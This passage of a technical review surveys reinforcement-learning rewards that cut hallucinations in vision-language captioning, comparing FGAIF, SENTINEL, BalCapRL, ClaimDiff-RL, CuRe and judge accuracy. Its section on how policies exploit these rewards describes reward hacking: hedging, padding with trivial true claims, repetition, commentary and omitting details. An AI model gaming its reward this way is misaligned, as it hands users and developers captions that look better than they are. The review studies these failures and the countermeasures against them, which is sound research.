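With that assumption, weights of 1 and no mistakes by any of the models, the kitchen description would get these rewards:

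| Sub-sentence | Object | Attribute | Relation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman in a red apron stands at a stove. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pans are on it, | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| and a clock on the wall reads 11:20. | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A cat sleeps under the table. | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

A penalty can also affect tokens outside its sub-sentence. In PPO, a token's advantage depends on all the rewards that come after it, so the penalty for the cat can also affect the red apron, which is mentioned earlier, but the penalty for the pans can't affect the cat, which is mentioned later. PPO's additional model limits this effect by predicting the reward still to come. If it predicts well, its prediction drops at the word "cat", and most of the penalty falls there. The model could in principle also learn from a single reward at the end, but frequent rewards make this much easier.

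### What the separate rewards contributed

Jing and Du trained a 2023 LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters and compared the full method with versions that lacked one reward model, used a single coarse reward model, or skipped reinforcement learning.

| Version | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | CHAIR, descriptions with a false object | FaithScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reward models | 36% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
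| Without the object model | 56% | 6.8% | 89.9% |
| Without the attribute model | 45% | 6.3% | 90.3% |
| Without the relation model | 44% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| One coarse reward model | 60% | 7.0% | 89.5% |
| No reinforcement learning | 67% | 7.0% | 89.1% |

On MMHal-Bench, separate and coarse rewards differ by about 23 of 96 answers, which is too large to dismiss as chance. But most of those questions need only a few words in reply, and credit assignment should matter most in long texts. In the descriptions, the difference is eight out of 1,000 images, which could easily be chance. The coarse version also combines the error types as well as the sentences. Testing a single reward model that scored each sub-sentence without distinguishing error types would have shown which change mattered. Removing the object model hurt results on MMHal-Bench nearly as much as using the coarse reward, so the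 separation by type may be important.

The original LLaVA 7B had a false object in 22.0% of its descriptions, but the version without reinforcement learning was already at 7.0%, so most of the improvement did not come from reinforcement learning. A likely reason is length, since FGAIF's descriptions were less than a third as long as the original model's (60.2 against 216.0). The shorter descriptions still seem useful. On another benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rated FGAIF's detailed descriptions 93.6 and the original model's 75.4.

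### Rewards for single tokens

A wrong sub-sentence such as "and a clock on the wall reads 11:20" still contains mostly correct words. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained a reward model that judges every token. To produce the labels without a judge, they had Llama 3.1 70B make small changes to correct captions without access to the image, such as turning one duck into four, and counted the changed tokens as bad. The changes covered eight categories, including colours, numbers, positions and text in the image.

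The larger of the two TLDR models labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of tokens are good, so a model that labelled every token good would score nearly as well. A more informative measure is average precision on the bad tokens, which shows how well a model ranks them above the good ones, with 100 as a perfect score. TLDR reached 45.7, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4o with a prompt. It was weakest on spatial relations. The test captions contained the same kind of artificial errors as the training data, so TLDR could do worse on a policy's own mistakes.

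Fu and colleagues put the original output layer back on the network they had trained as a reward model and kept only a quarter of the weight changes, rather than using these rewards in PPO or DPO. The share of captions with an error fell from 17.5% to 4.0% for the small PaliGemma model, but only from 15 to 14 of 800 captions for Llama 3.2 11B. A TLDR model counted the captions with errors, so these figures may miss errors that the retrained model and its evaluator share. The evidence that the token labels help people is stronger. Three annotators averaged 33 seconds to correct a caption with the bad tokens marked, and 111 seconds when they knew only that the caption contained an error.

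*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues) derives token rewards without labels. It compares the policy's predictions for each token given the original image and given a corrupted copy. A large difference shows that the token depends on the image. This could help against errors from the language prior, such as mentioning a cat whatever the picture shows. It is less suited to misreadings, since a misread time such as "11:20" may still depend heavily on the image.

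### Training only on the wrong words

*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) applies the DPO loss only to the words that GPT-4 changes when it corrects a false answer. If the model misreads a clock, for example, the corrected span "10:10" replaces the better answer y_w in the loss, and the false span "11:20" replaces the worse answer y_l. The method, TL-DPO, resembles RLHF-V's dense DPO with an extremely large weight on the corrected tokens. A second loss term trains the policy to assign a lower probability to the correct answer when a mask covers the relevant object, in this case the clock.

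The derivation assumes that only the changed spans differ in quality. That is reasonable when the correction fixes a misread clock, but a cat that isn't in the image has no correct counterpart, and changing one statement can make a later one false. Restricting the comparison to the changed spans also makes little difference when the edit is small, because most of the shared words already cancel in plain DPO.

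For LLaVA 1.5 7B, the share of answers with a false object fell from 66.8% to 20.1%. The span loss alone lowered it further, to 14.6%, but the combination did better on general benchmarks. Yoon and colleagues do not include plain DPO on the same pairs in their ablation, so it is unknown how much the restriction itself contributes. Results varied on other models. The share fell from 18.4% to 7.6% for InternVL 2.5 but rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.1%, for a Llama 3 model.

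### Stopping at the first false sentence

An error can also lead to further errors. Once a description wrongly mentions a cat, a sentence about its food bowl naturally follows. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, tested this by replacing the second sentence of LLaVA 1.5's descriptions with one free of false objects. The later sentences contained fewer false objects and more real ones.

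Their training method, SENTINEL, builds preference pairs one sentence at a time. The policy samples several possible next sentences, and a parser extracts the objects they mention. Two object detectors then look for each object in the image. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors miss one of its objects, and as correct if both find all of them. The training data excludes objects on which the detectors disagree. A correct and a hallucinated sentence form a pair, and the correct one joins the description before the policy samples again. The loss is the same as in DPO, except that y_w and y_l are single sentences and their probabilities also depend on c, the text before them. In the kitchen, c might be "A woman in a red apron stands at a stove", y_w a sentence about the pan on the stove, and y_l one about a cat beside it. The policy therefore learns what to write at the point where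 the first error would occur. The detectors check only whether objects exist, so the method cannot directly correct errors in the number of pans or the time.

Training on 8,600 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's Object HalBench answers with a false object from 52.7% to 4.3%. Scores on general visual questions hardly changed. But the main results do not include coverage, so the descriptions may also have left out more real objects, as RLAIF-V's did.

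The supplement to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) contains a fairly direct test of local feedback. Standard DPO on the same number of pairs of whole descriptions reached a hallucination rate of 10.1%. Feedback on single sentences was clearly better, though whole descriptions achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement. The text before each pair mattered about as much as the choice between sentences and whole descriptions. The rate was 8.6% when Peng and colleagues built the pairs on the policy's ordinary text instead of checked sentences, and 14.3% when they used hallucinated text.

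When GPT-4 rewrote both sentences in each pair, the rate rose only from 4.3% to 4.8%. A mismatch in style between the two answers may therefore do more harm than the rewriting itself.

### When the penalty hits the wrong words

If a description invents a cat and then adds "Its bowl is by the door," a reward that applies strictly to each sentence penalizes the bowl as much as the cat. The policy may learn not to mention bowls after cats, although the second error would probably not have occurred without the first. SENTINEL avoids this by training on text without earlier false objects, and PPO can assign part of the later penalty to the mention of the cat.

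How often errors build up like this is less certain than Peng and colleagues' results suggest. Hu and colleagues divided descriptions from six models into quarters and found that sentences contradicting the reference caption were most common in the middle. In three models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B, they were less common in the last quarter than in the first. But this analysis probably labels most sentences about invented objects "generic", and generic sentences became more common towards the end in all six models, most of all in LLaVA. Some of these sentences may contain the false objects that Peng and colleagues counted.

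Local rewards also depend more directly on the judge's individual verdicts. If LLaVA 1.5 mistakenly rejects the red apron, FGAIF's attribute model learns to do the same and penalizes the correct words. In a SENTINEL comparison, 19.3% of the trained model's answers contained a false object when the verdicts came from OmDet, a detector that often reports objects that are not there, compared with 6.6% when they came from the two detectors SENTINEL uses.

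Even a correct verdict can penalize harmless words. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, studied this in visual reasoning, where a model writes out its steps before answering a question. A checking model quotes the false passages, and GRPO's advantage for each token becomes

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\, m_t\, |A|,$$

where m_t is 1 inside a quoted passage and 0 elsewhere. They set α to 0.1, which makes this a mild correction. In a description with an advantage of 1.41, the tokens of "11:20" would get 1.27, so the wrong time would still become more likely, only by less.

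With this setting, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 83.2% of the questions correctly on V*, a test of small details in large images, compared with 80.1% for ordinary GRPO. At α = 0.3, its score fell to 78.5%. The test has only 191 images, but two of the three other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Min and colleagues attribute the decline to penalties on articles, prepositions and other harmless words inside the quoted passages.

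### Why newer systems often return to one number

Local rewards remain in use in 2026, including in tasks close to image description. In *ATTEST* (2026), which deals with long audio recordings, each token receives the advantage of its segment. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) converts a checking model's scores for passages of reasoning about video into weights for individual tokens.

Several recent systems for describing images and video check claims separately but combine the verdicts into one reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* does this for images, and *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does it for video. *VCap* (2026) also gives each description a single reward, which GRPO applies to every token.

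One reason for using a single reward is probably that it can account for omissions. If a description never mentions the table, there are no words about it to penalize. A single reward can count the missing table and weigh it against false claims, and *ClaimDiff-RL* presents control over this trade-off as a main advantage of its design. A single reward is also convenient with GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same image. Whole descriptions of a kitchen are easy to compare, but the third sentence may be about a clock in one and a cat in another. PPO can handle this difference with an additional model that GRPO doesn't use.

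A single reward can still take position into account. Hu and colleagues record where each verdict applies, then add a bonus for correct details in the middle half of a description and a penalty for generic sentences in the last quarter. They combine the verdicts, bonus and penalty into one GRPO reward. In the untrained Qwen3-VL 4B, the share of contradicted sentences was 9.6 percentage points higher in the middle than in the first quarter. Training with this reward reduced the gap to 3.6 points, while training with a judge that gave only one overall score reduced it to 5.8 points. Without the bonus for the middle, the gap after training was 10.3 points.

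## Rewards that count omissions as well as false claims

### Why counting only errors rewards silence

RLAIF-V subtracts one point for each rejected claim, so an empty description gets the best possible score, zero. Adding a claim can lower the score but never raise it. Even if the judge has a 99% chance of accepting "There is a clock on the wall", adding this claim lowers the score by 0.01 points on average.

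Precision is less strict. Suppose the judge has accepted k of the n claims in a description and would accept one more claim with probability p. With the extra claim, the expected precision is

$$\frac{k+p}{n+1},$$

which is higher than k/n only if p is higher than k/n. In other words, a claim pays only if its chance of acceptance exceeds the description's current precision. If the judge has accepted nine of ten claims, adding one with an 80% chance lowers the expected precision from 90% to 89.1%. In a worse description, with four accepted claims out of seven, the same claim would raise it from 57% to 60%. The bar therefore rises as the policy improves, and the policy learns to leave out details that it would usually get right.

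Suppose the policy could make six claims about the kitchen photograph, with 99%, 97%, 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% chances of being true. Making all six gives an expected precision of 87%, while making only the first gives 99%. If the first claim is "There is a woman", a description containing only that sentence has the highest expected score under this reward.

Training rarely goes this far, because the preference pairs for DPO come from the policy's own samples, which are almost never empty, and RLAIF-V balances the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. But the effect is visible in trained models. For example, RLAIF-V's smaller model mentioned fewer of the objects in the images after training than before. *Painting with Words* points out that a policy can also avoid rejected claims by making correct but irrelevant ones.

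Adding coverage to the reward changes the calculation. Suppose the reward is the average of precision and coverage, and the reference caption contains ten claims. The description again has nine accepted claims out of ten, and the policy could add a claim about something that the reference caption mentions. If the claim is right, coverage rises by a tenth. The claim raises the expected reward if

$$\frac{p-0.9}{11} + \frac{p}{10} > 0,$$

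which is true for any p above 43%. Without coverage, p had to be above 90%. The policy now has a reason to mention things that it recognizes fairly well, but it also has a reason to guess, because a claim that is more likely wrong than right can still pay. How much guessing a reward encourages depends on how it weighs omissions against false claims.

### DCScore and FeedQuill

*Painting with Words*, by researchers at ByteDance, introduced both a metric, DCScore, and a training method, FeedQuill. For DCScore, people split a human-written reference caption into claims, and a language model splits the description. A language model then matches the two lists, and GPT-4o checks each claim in the description against the image. The two parts of the score are

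$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{M+X}{R+X}.$$

N is the number of claims in the description and T the number of true ones. R is the number of claims in the reference caption, M the number of claims that appear in both texts, and X the number of true claims in the description that the reference caption lacks.

Take the description "A woman wearing a red apron is standing at a stove with one pan on it. There is a table in the room, and a clock on the wall reads 11:20." It has seven claims, of which only the time is false. Suppose the reference caption has eight claims. Five match claims in the description, and the other three are the correct time and two details about a window. The table claim is true but missing from the reference caption, so X is 1. Precision is 6/7, or 86%, and coverage is (5 + 1)/(8 + 1), or 67%. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.75. DCScore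 calculates F1 once for all claims and once for only the descriptive ones, then averages the two.

Without the extra details in X, coverage would be 5/8, and the policy would get no credit for mentioning the table. On 500 captions, including such details raised DCScore's correlation with human ratings from 0.62 to 0.66. The correlation was 0.35 for RLAIF-V's score and 0.19 for FaithScore. Neither score measures coverage, but both also differ from DCScore in their judges and in how they split captions, so coverage may explain only part of the gap.

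FeedQuill needs no reference caption, because it counts claims instead of measuring coverage. Several open vision-language models check the claims in each sampled description. In one set of preference pairs, the preferred description is the one with the larger share of correct claims, and in another it is the one with more claims, whether or not they are correct. Each set is used to train a separate reward model, and PPO uses the sum of their outputs as the reward.

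An ablation on two LLaVA 1.5 models shows how much each part matters. The figures are DCScores on DeCapBench, a set of 400 images with long human-written captions.

| Reward | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Share of correct claims only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of claims only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding only the share of correct claims barely helped, and rewarding only the number of claims made the descriptions much worse, since nothing stopped the policy from inventing details. Combining the two rewards worked far better than using either alone. Part of this advantage comes from the metric, which measures the same two qualities that the reward encourages. But the share of the smaller model's descriptions with a false object also fell, from 47.8% to 5.1%, compared with 8.5% after training on RLAIF-V's preference data.

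FeedQuill also benefited from descriptions by other models. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 26.3 when all the pairs came from its own samples, 34.8 when they came from other models, and 37.7 with both. This seems to contradict RLAIF-V's finding that both answers in a pair should come from the current policy. The results probably differ because FeedQuill uses its pairs only to train the reward models. PPO then trains the policy on its own text, so the policy never has to imitate another model's wording.

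### BalCapRL: precision, coverage and language

BalCapRL, which Ye and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026, drops the separate reward models. During training, a judge (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments) splits each new description into claims and scores it directly. The method uses three rewards. Precision is the share of the description's claims that are true and pass the pointability rule. Coverage is the share of claims in a GPT-5-mini reference caption that the description also contains. The third reward is the average of the judge's ratings for clarity, fluency and coherence, each given from 1 to 10 and then rescaled.

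The language reward is included because precision and coverage don't measure how well a description reads. A list of correct facts could score perfectly on both and still be tiresome to read.

#### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO normally adds up all the rewards and then compares the totals within a group of descriptions. Two descriptions with the same total get the same advantage, even if their individual rewards differ. BalCapRL instead applies GRPO's advantage formula to precision, coverage and language separately, adds the three results with fixed weights, and normalizes the sum again over the whole training batch. It adapts this technique from GDPO, an earlier method.

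Here is an example with three descriptions and only two rewards, equally weighted and without the final normalization:

| Description | Precision | Coverage | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.71 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.71 | −1.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.36 |

The first two descriptions have the same total, 1.30, so ordinary GRPO scores them equally. Precision varies less than coverage in this group, so normalizing each reward before adding them makes a difference of 0.10 in precision count for more than the same difference in coverage. The first description then scores well above the second. Normalizing first keeps the reward with the widest spread from dominating the others. But if all the descriptions have nearly the same precision, it also magnifies tiny differences that may only reflect the judge's mistakes.

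#### A length rule with two limits

BalCapRL also sets the language reward to zero if a description is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference caption. Ye and colleagues allowed this range because penalizing every deviation from the reference length could push the policy towards that length too early in training.

The researchers tested the parts of the method on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, giving the three rewards equal weights. DCScore measures correctness and coverage. CaptionQA measures how well a model can answer questions about an image from the caption alone. CapArena compares captions with those of other models, and its scores can be negative.

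| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards added before normalizing | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No coverage reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
| No length rule | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
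| Upper length limit only | 39.4 | 71.4 | −31.0 | 80 |

The most surprising result is that removing the coverage reward lowered DCScore by only 0.2 points, although DCScore measures coverage. Removing the length rule shrank descriptions to 81 words, even with the coverage reward still in place. In this setup, the lower length limit seems to have been the main safeguard against omissions. An upper limit alone, set here at three times the reference length, made almost no difference.

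The quality of the reference captions also mattered. Replacing the new GPT-5-mini captions with older ones by GPT-4V lowered DCScore to 46.8, below the score with no coverage reward. A reference caption that contains errors or omits important things can teach the policy the wrong priorities. However, the older captions also changed the length limits, so the coverage reward may not be the only cause of the drop.

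Without the language reward, descriptions grew to 375 words. They did slightly better on DCScore and CaptionQA but much worse in direct comparisons on CapArena. This version also had no working length rule, because the rule acts through the language reward, so it is unclear from this test which of the two kept the text short. The full method scored −12.0 on CapArena in one set of tests and −19.0 in another with the same settings, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

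For the final models, Ye and colleagues gave precision a weight of 0.1 and the other two rewards 0.3 each. Raising the precision weight from 0 to 0.1 increased DCScore from 41.2 to 50.8, and raising it further to 0.4 added only about one more point.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | −94.0 | 74 |
| with FeedQuill | 34.5 | – | – | – |
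| with BalCapRL | 36.6 | 55.4 | −65.0 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| with BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
| with BalCapRL | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 192 |

All three models improved on all three benchmarks. BalCapRL also outperformed two other recent methods, CapRL and RubiCap, in every comparison except one, in which CapRL scored higher on CaptionQA with captions more than twice as long. The advantage over FeedQuill is small and is based on comparing one team's results with another's published figure. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on ten general vision benchmarks barely changed, from 72.6 before training to 72.7 after.

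### ClaimDiff-RL: comparing two captions difference by difference

*ClaimDiff-RL*, also from May 2026, compares two captions instead of splitting the description into a full list of claims. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption that it wrote in advance. It looks for differences between the captions, such as a different time on the clock or a table that only one of them mentions, and can skip everything on which they agree.

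The judge then checks each difference against the image and decides whether the image supports the policy's caption, the reference caption, both or neither. The reference caption can be wrong too, so the policy does not lose points for contradicting it when the image supports the policy. For each caption with an error, the judge gives the error a free-text label, such as "count mismatch" or "text omission", and grades its severity. False statements are major errors, missing or incomplete details are medium, and problems of style or tone are minor. The default weights are 1.6 for major errors, 1.25 for medium and 1 for minor.

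The method has two ways of turning the errors into a reward. The relative reward compares the policy's errors with those in the reference caption:

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{clamp}\left(\frac{E_A - E_B}{W_{\max}D},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

The actor-only reward uses just the policy's errors ("actor" is another word for the policy):

$$R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W_{\max}D}.$$

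D is the number of differences, E_A and E_B are the total weights of the errors in the policy's caption and the reference caption, respectively, and W_max is the largest weight. The clamp function keeps the fraction between −1 and 1.

Suppose the judge finds five differences between two captions of the kitchen:

| Difference | Policy's error | Reference caption's error |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has the clock at 11:20, the reference caption at 10:10 | 1.6 | – |
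| The policy calls the plain kitchen "luxurious" | 1 | – |
| Only the policy mentions the table | – | 1.25 |
| "Apron" or "kitchen apron" | – | – |
| "Stove" or "cooker" | – | – |

Then E_A is 2.6, E_B is 1.25 and W_max × D is 1.6 × 5 = 8. The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.35/8 ≈ 0.416, slightly below the 0.5 that the policy would get for matching the reference caption. The actor-only reward is 1 − 2.6/8 = 0.675.

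The policy no longer benefits from writing nothing under either reward. Every difference would then be an omission by the policy, so the actor-only reward would be 1 − 1.25/1.6 ≈ 0.22 and the relative reward about 0.11. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward instead of the maximum, because a vague caption might otherwise score well by giving the judge nothing to compare.

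The weights also determine when the policy does better by guessing than by leaving a detail out. If the reference caption correctly mentions the time on the clock, the penalty is 1.25 for omitting the time, 1.6 for getting it wrong, and zero for getting it right. Guessing is then better if the chance of being right is above 1 − 1.25/1.6, or about 22%. If all errors had equal weights, guessing would be better even with almost no chance of being right.

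The two rewards differ in how they treat details that the reference caption lacks. Under the relative reward, mentioning the table helps the policy because the omission counts against the reference caption. Under the actor-only reward, mentioning it only adds a difference without an error, which makes the policy's errors count for less. Harmless differences in wording have the same effect. Five more such differences would raise the actor-only reward in the example from 0.675 to 0.84, although the caption would be no more accurate.

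#### Comparison with whole-description scores

The policy was Qwen3-VL 32B, fine-tuned on long captions written by Gemini 3 Pro. The team trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, using one of four rewards. Two were the rewards above, and the other two were grades from 0 to 10 that the same judge gave the whole caption, one with a reference caption and one without.

The whole-caption grades rose quickly during training, but the captions got shorter and left out more, especially without a reference caption. This explains part of the drop in false claims. Including coverage in the judge's grading criteria was evidently not enough to prevent these omissions. The judge's instructions also warned against rewarding hedges, but they penalized hallucination more than omission, which may have encouraged short captions.

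The table gives F1 scores on Capability, a benchmark that tests different kinds of detail in captions.

| Reward | Average of all categories | Number of objects | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Whole-caption grade with reference caption | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Whole-caption grade without reference caption | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
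| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |

Only the relative reward raised the average. The policy trained with it did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro on counting objects and on spatial relations, where Gemini scored 48.5 and 62.8, although Gemini had written the reference captions and judged the differences. The policy can surpass Gemini because the relative reward gives it credit for correcting those captions. Gemini's overall average was still higher, at 75.7.

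The actor-only reward steadily reduced false claims without adding many omissions, but the average on Capability stayed about the same. Checking differences one by one therefore does not guarantee better captions, and how the verdicts are turned into a reward also matters.

#### Choosing between false claims and omissions

The team also trained the policy with the relative reward and three sets of severity weights. They counted errors on 160 images with human-written captions.

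| Weights for minor, medium and major errors | False claims per caption | Omissions per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Increasing the weight on false claims relative to omissions leads the policy to make fewer false claims but leave out more. Over the whole range of weights, it avoids two false claims for each additional omission. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the use. A blind person who wants to know whether a pan is on the stove may prefer an omission to a false answer, while in image search some errors might be acceptable for the sake of more detail.

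The same judge model that gave the rewards also counted these errors, so the counts may miss mistakes that the policy has learned to make without the judge detecting them. Human experts confirmed 87% of a sample of the judge's labels, which makes the overall trend believable. Omissions are counted only when the human-written captions mention the missing detail.

### How policies exploit these rewards

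Rewarding coverage discourages omissions, but it also creates new ways to gain reward without describing the image better. *ClaimDiff-RL*, BalCapRL and a method for video captions each include rules against some of them.

#### Hedging

If a false statement costs more than a vague one, a policy can write "the clock possibly reads 11:20" or "a red or orange apron". *ClaimDiff-RL* tells the judge to count such wording as an error when the image is clear, and to accept it when the image really is ambiguous. A second rule uses a word list and involves no judge. It multiplies the reward by

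$$\exp\left(-0.1 \times \max(0,\ n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\right),$$

where n_amb is the number of hedges in the caption and n_free is the number allowed, one for every full 90 words. A caption of 200 words may contain two hedges without penalty. With five, it has three too many, and its reward shrinks by a factor of 0.74, for example from 0.675 to 0.50.

The penalty roughly halved the rate of hedges, from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words. False claims hardly changed (from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption), and neither did omissions (from 0.76 to 0.80), so the policy did not replace many of its hedges with false statements.

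The word list does not distinguish justified hedges from unjustified ones. A policy that describes a blurred photograph loses reward for its third "probably" in 200 words even if all three are appropriate. The list also includes "about" and "around", so a simple search would count "a scarf around her neck" as a hedge. The penalty reduces evasive wording, but it cannot teach the policy to express uncertainty only when it is uncertain.

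#### Repetition and commentary

Repeating a true claim can raise precision. If four of eight claims are true and the policy repeats a true one, precision rises from 50% to 56%, unless the splitting model removes duplicates. FeedQuill's claim count also rises. Coverage does not reward repetition, because each reference claim counts only once, however often the description mentions it.

In BalCapRL, the judge lowers the clarity rating for redundant wording. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes a rule that treats repetition as an error, but the prompt in its appendix mentions only hedging.

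Commentary can raise precision too. When Ye and colleagues removed the pointability rule, the policy filled its captions with remarks about balance, harmony and calm. One caption, for an image of three stone blocks, ended by calling the picture a testament to the beauty of nature. DCScore fell to 39.2 and CapArena to −85.7, both well below the untrained model's scores.

#### Padding with true trivia

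Trivial claims such as "The wall has a surface" raise precision and pass the pointability rule. They also raise coverage under DCScore's formula, because each true claim missing from the reference caption adds one to both the numerator and the denominator.

CuRe, a reward for video captions that researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University presented in July 2026 in *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, limits this. A true claim earns full credit only if it matches the reference caption, and half credit otherwise:

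$$p = \frac{M + 0.5\,X}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{M + 0.5\min(X,\,R-M)}{R + 0.5\min(X,\,R-M)}.$$

The letters mean the same as in DCScore's formula. The cap, min(X, R − M), limits the extra claims counted towards coverage to the number of reference claims the caption missed. The reward is 0.7p + 0.3r, minus a penalty of up to 0.2 if the caption has more than 1.5 times as many claims as the reference caption. An empty caption gets a precision of zero.

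CuRe calculates these scores separately for ten categories and takes a weighted average, with the highest weight on actions. The kitchen description illustrates the effect without the categories. It makes seven claims, of which six are true and five match claims in the reference caption, which has eight. Suppose the policy adds ten trivial but true claims.

| Score | Original description | With ten trivial claims |
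|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 86% | 94% |
| Coverage as in DCScore | 67% | 84% |
| 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × coverage | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CuRe's reward | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Padding raises the ordinary reward but lowers CuRe's. However, CuRe doesn't distinguish trivial details from useful ones that the reference caption lacks. For example, the table in the original description is a useful detail that is in the picture but not in the reference caption, and leaving it out would raise CuRe's reward from 0.74 to 0.77. Half credit thus brings back some of the incentive to omit anything outside the reference caption. The quality of reference captions therefore matters more than in *ClaimDiff-RL*, where the relative reward rewards details that the reference caption missed.

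The CuRe team reports that without the cap, its policy could exploit the coverage reward by adding correct but redundant details, but gives no figures. The team tested the adjusted formulas together on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. The results below are for DREAM-1K, a benchmark that compares the events in a generated video description with those in a reference description.

| Reward | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
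|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 38.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole-caption grade | 36.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Plain precision and coverage | 42.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| CuRe's precision only | 43.1 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| CuRe's coverage only | 36.4 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| CuRe | 48.2 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

CuRe had the best F1, and nearly all the gain came from precision. Its coverage was lower than before reinforcement learning, so on this benchmark the policy still became more accurate partly by saying less. On a second benchmark, VCapsBench, coverage rose from 77.5% to 78.6%. The team ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

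The whole-caption grade barely reduced coverage here, unlike in *ClaimDiff-RL*. The two experiments used different judges, instructions and kinds of data, and either result could be the exception. Whole-caption grades do not always lead to short captions, but they provide no way to detect or adjust a shift in the balance between omissions and false claims.

*ClaimDiff-RL* lists shortcuts that a policy could still find under these rules, including repeating safe details and using hedges outside its word list. Its team used the checkpoint from step 200 for all four rewards because performance declined with further training.

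## How accurately vision-language models check claims

Every preference pair and AI-generated reward in the previous sections depends on a judge that can tell true claims from false ones. An AI judge is usually the same kind of model as the policy, and in self-judging it is the same model, so it could easily make the same mistakes. The usual answer is that checking a claim is easier than describing an image. Jing and Du concede that LLaVA 1.5, which checks the facts in FGAIF, may hallucinate too, but they argue that models tend not to hallucinate in short answers, which are all that yes/no questions need.

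This is partly plausible, because a judge that answers "Is there a cat under the table?" has no long text of its own to continue, and the question directs it to one part of the picture. But a one-word answer can still be wrong, for example if the judge says "yes" when there is no cat.

The evidence Jing and Du cite is also indirect. FActScore involves no images. In FaithScore, Jing and colleagues found that answers contain a larger share of false facts when they mention more objects. InstructBLIP's answers, for example, scored 0.895 when they mentioned one object and 0.662 when they mentioned ten. This finding supports the idea that long answers are riskier, but it does not measure how often a yes/no verdict is right.

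### Models that nearly always say yes

In a counterexample from the FGAIF paper, the original LLaVA 7B answered "yes" to 99.2% of POPE's questions about whether an object is in the image. The correct answer is "no" for half of these questions, so the model was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its F1 score was still 66.4%, because a model that always says "yes" finds every object that is there.

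If used as a judge, this model would accept nearly every claim in a description, including claims about objects that aren't in the image. The result does not invalidate FGAIF's labels, because FGAIF checks claims with the newer LLaVA 1.5, but it shows that a model can be inaccurate even when its answers are short.

Not all models have this tendency. In the same test, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" to 73.7% of the questions, while two versions of LLaVA trained on human preferences did so for only 41.8% and 39.0%. Training can therefore reverse the tendency, so anyone who uses a model as a judge has to measure that model's tendency.

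### Hit rates and false alarms

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The hit rate is the probability that the judge rejects a false claim, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it rejects a true one. A judge that accepts every claim has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero.

Many papers report only accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. This can mislead when most claims are true. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false. The table compares a judge that accepts every claim, an invented judge that rejects few claims, and a judge with the rates of HSA-DPO's trained detector on MHaluBench.

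| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Share of rejected claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 90% | – |
| Rejects few claims | 60% | 5% | 91.5% | 57% |
| HSA-DPO's detector | 83.9% | 12.3% | 87.3% | 43% |

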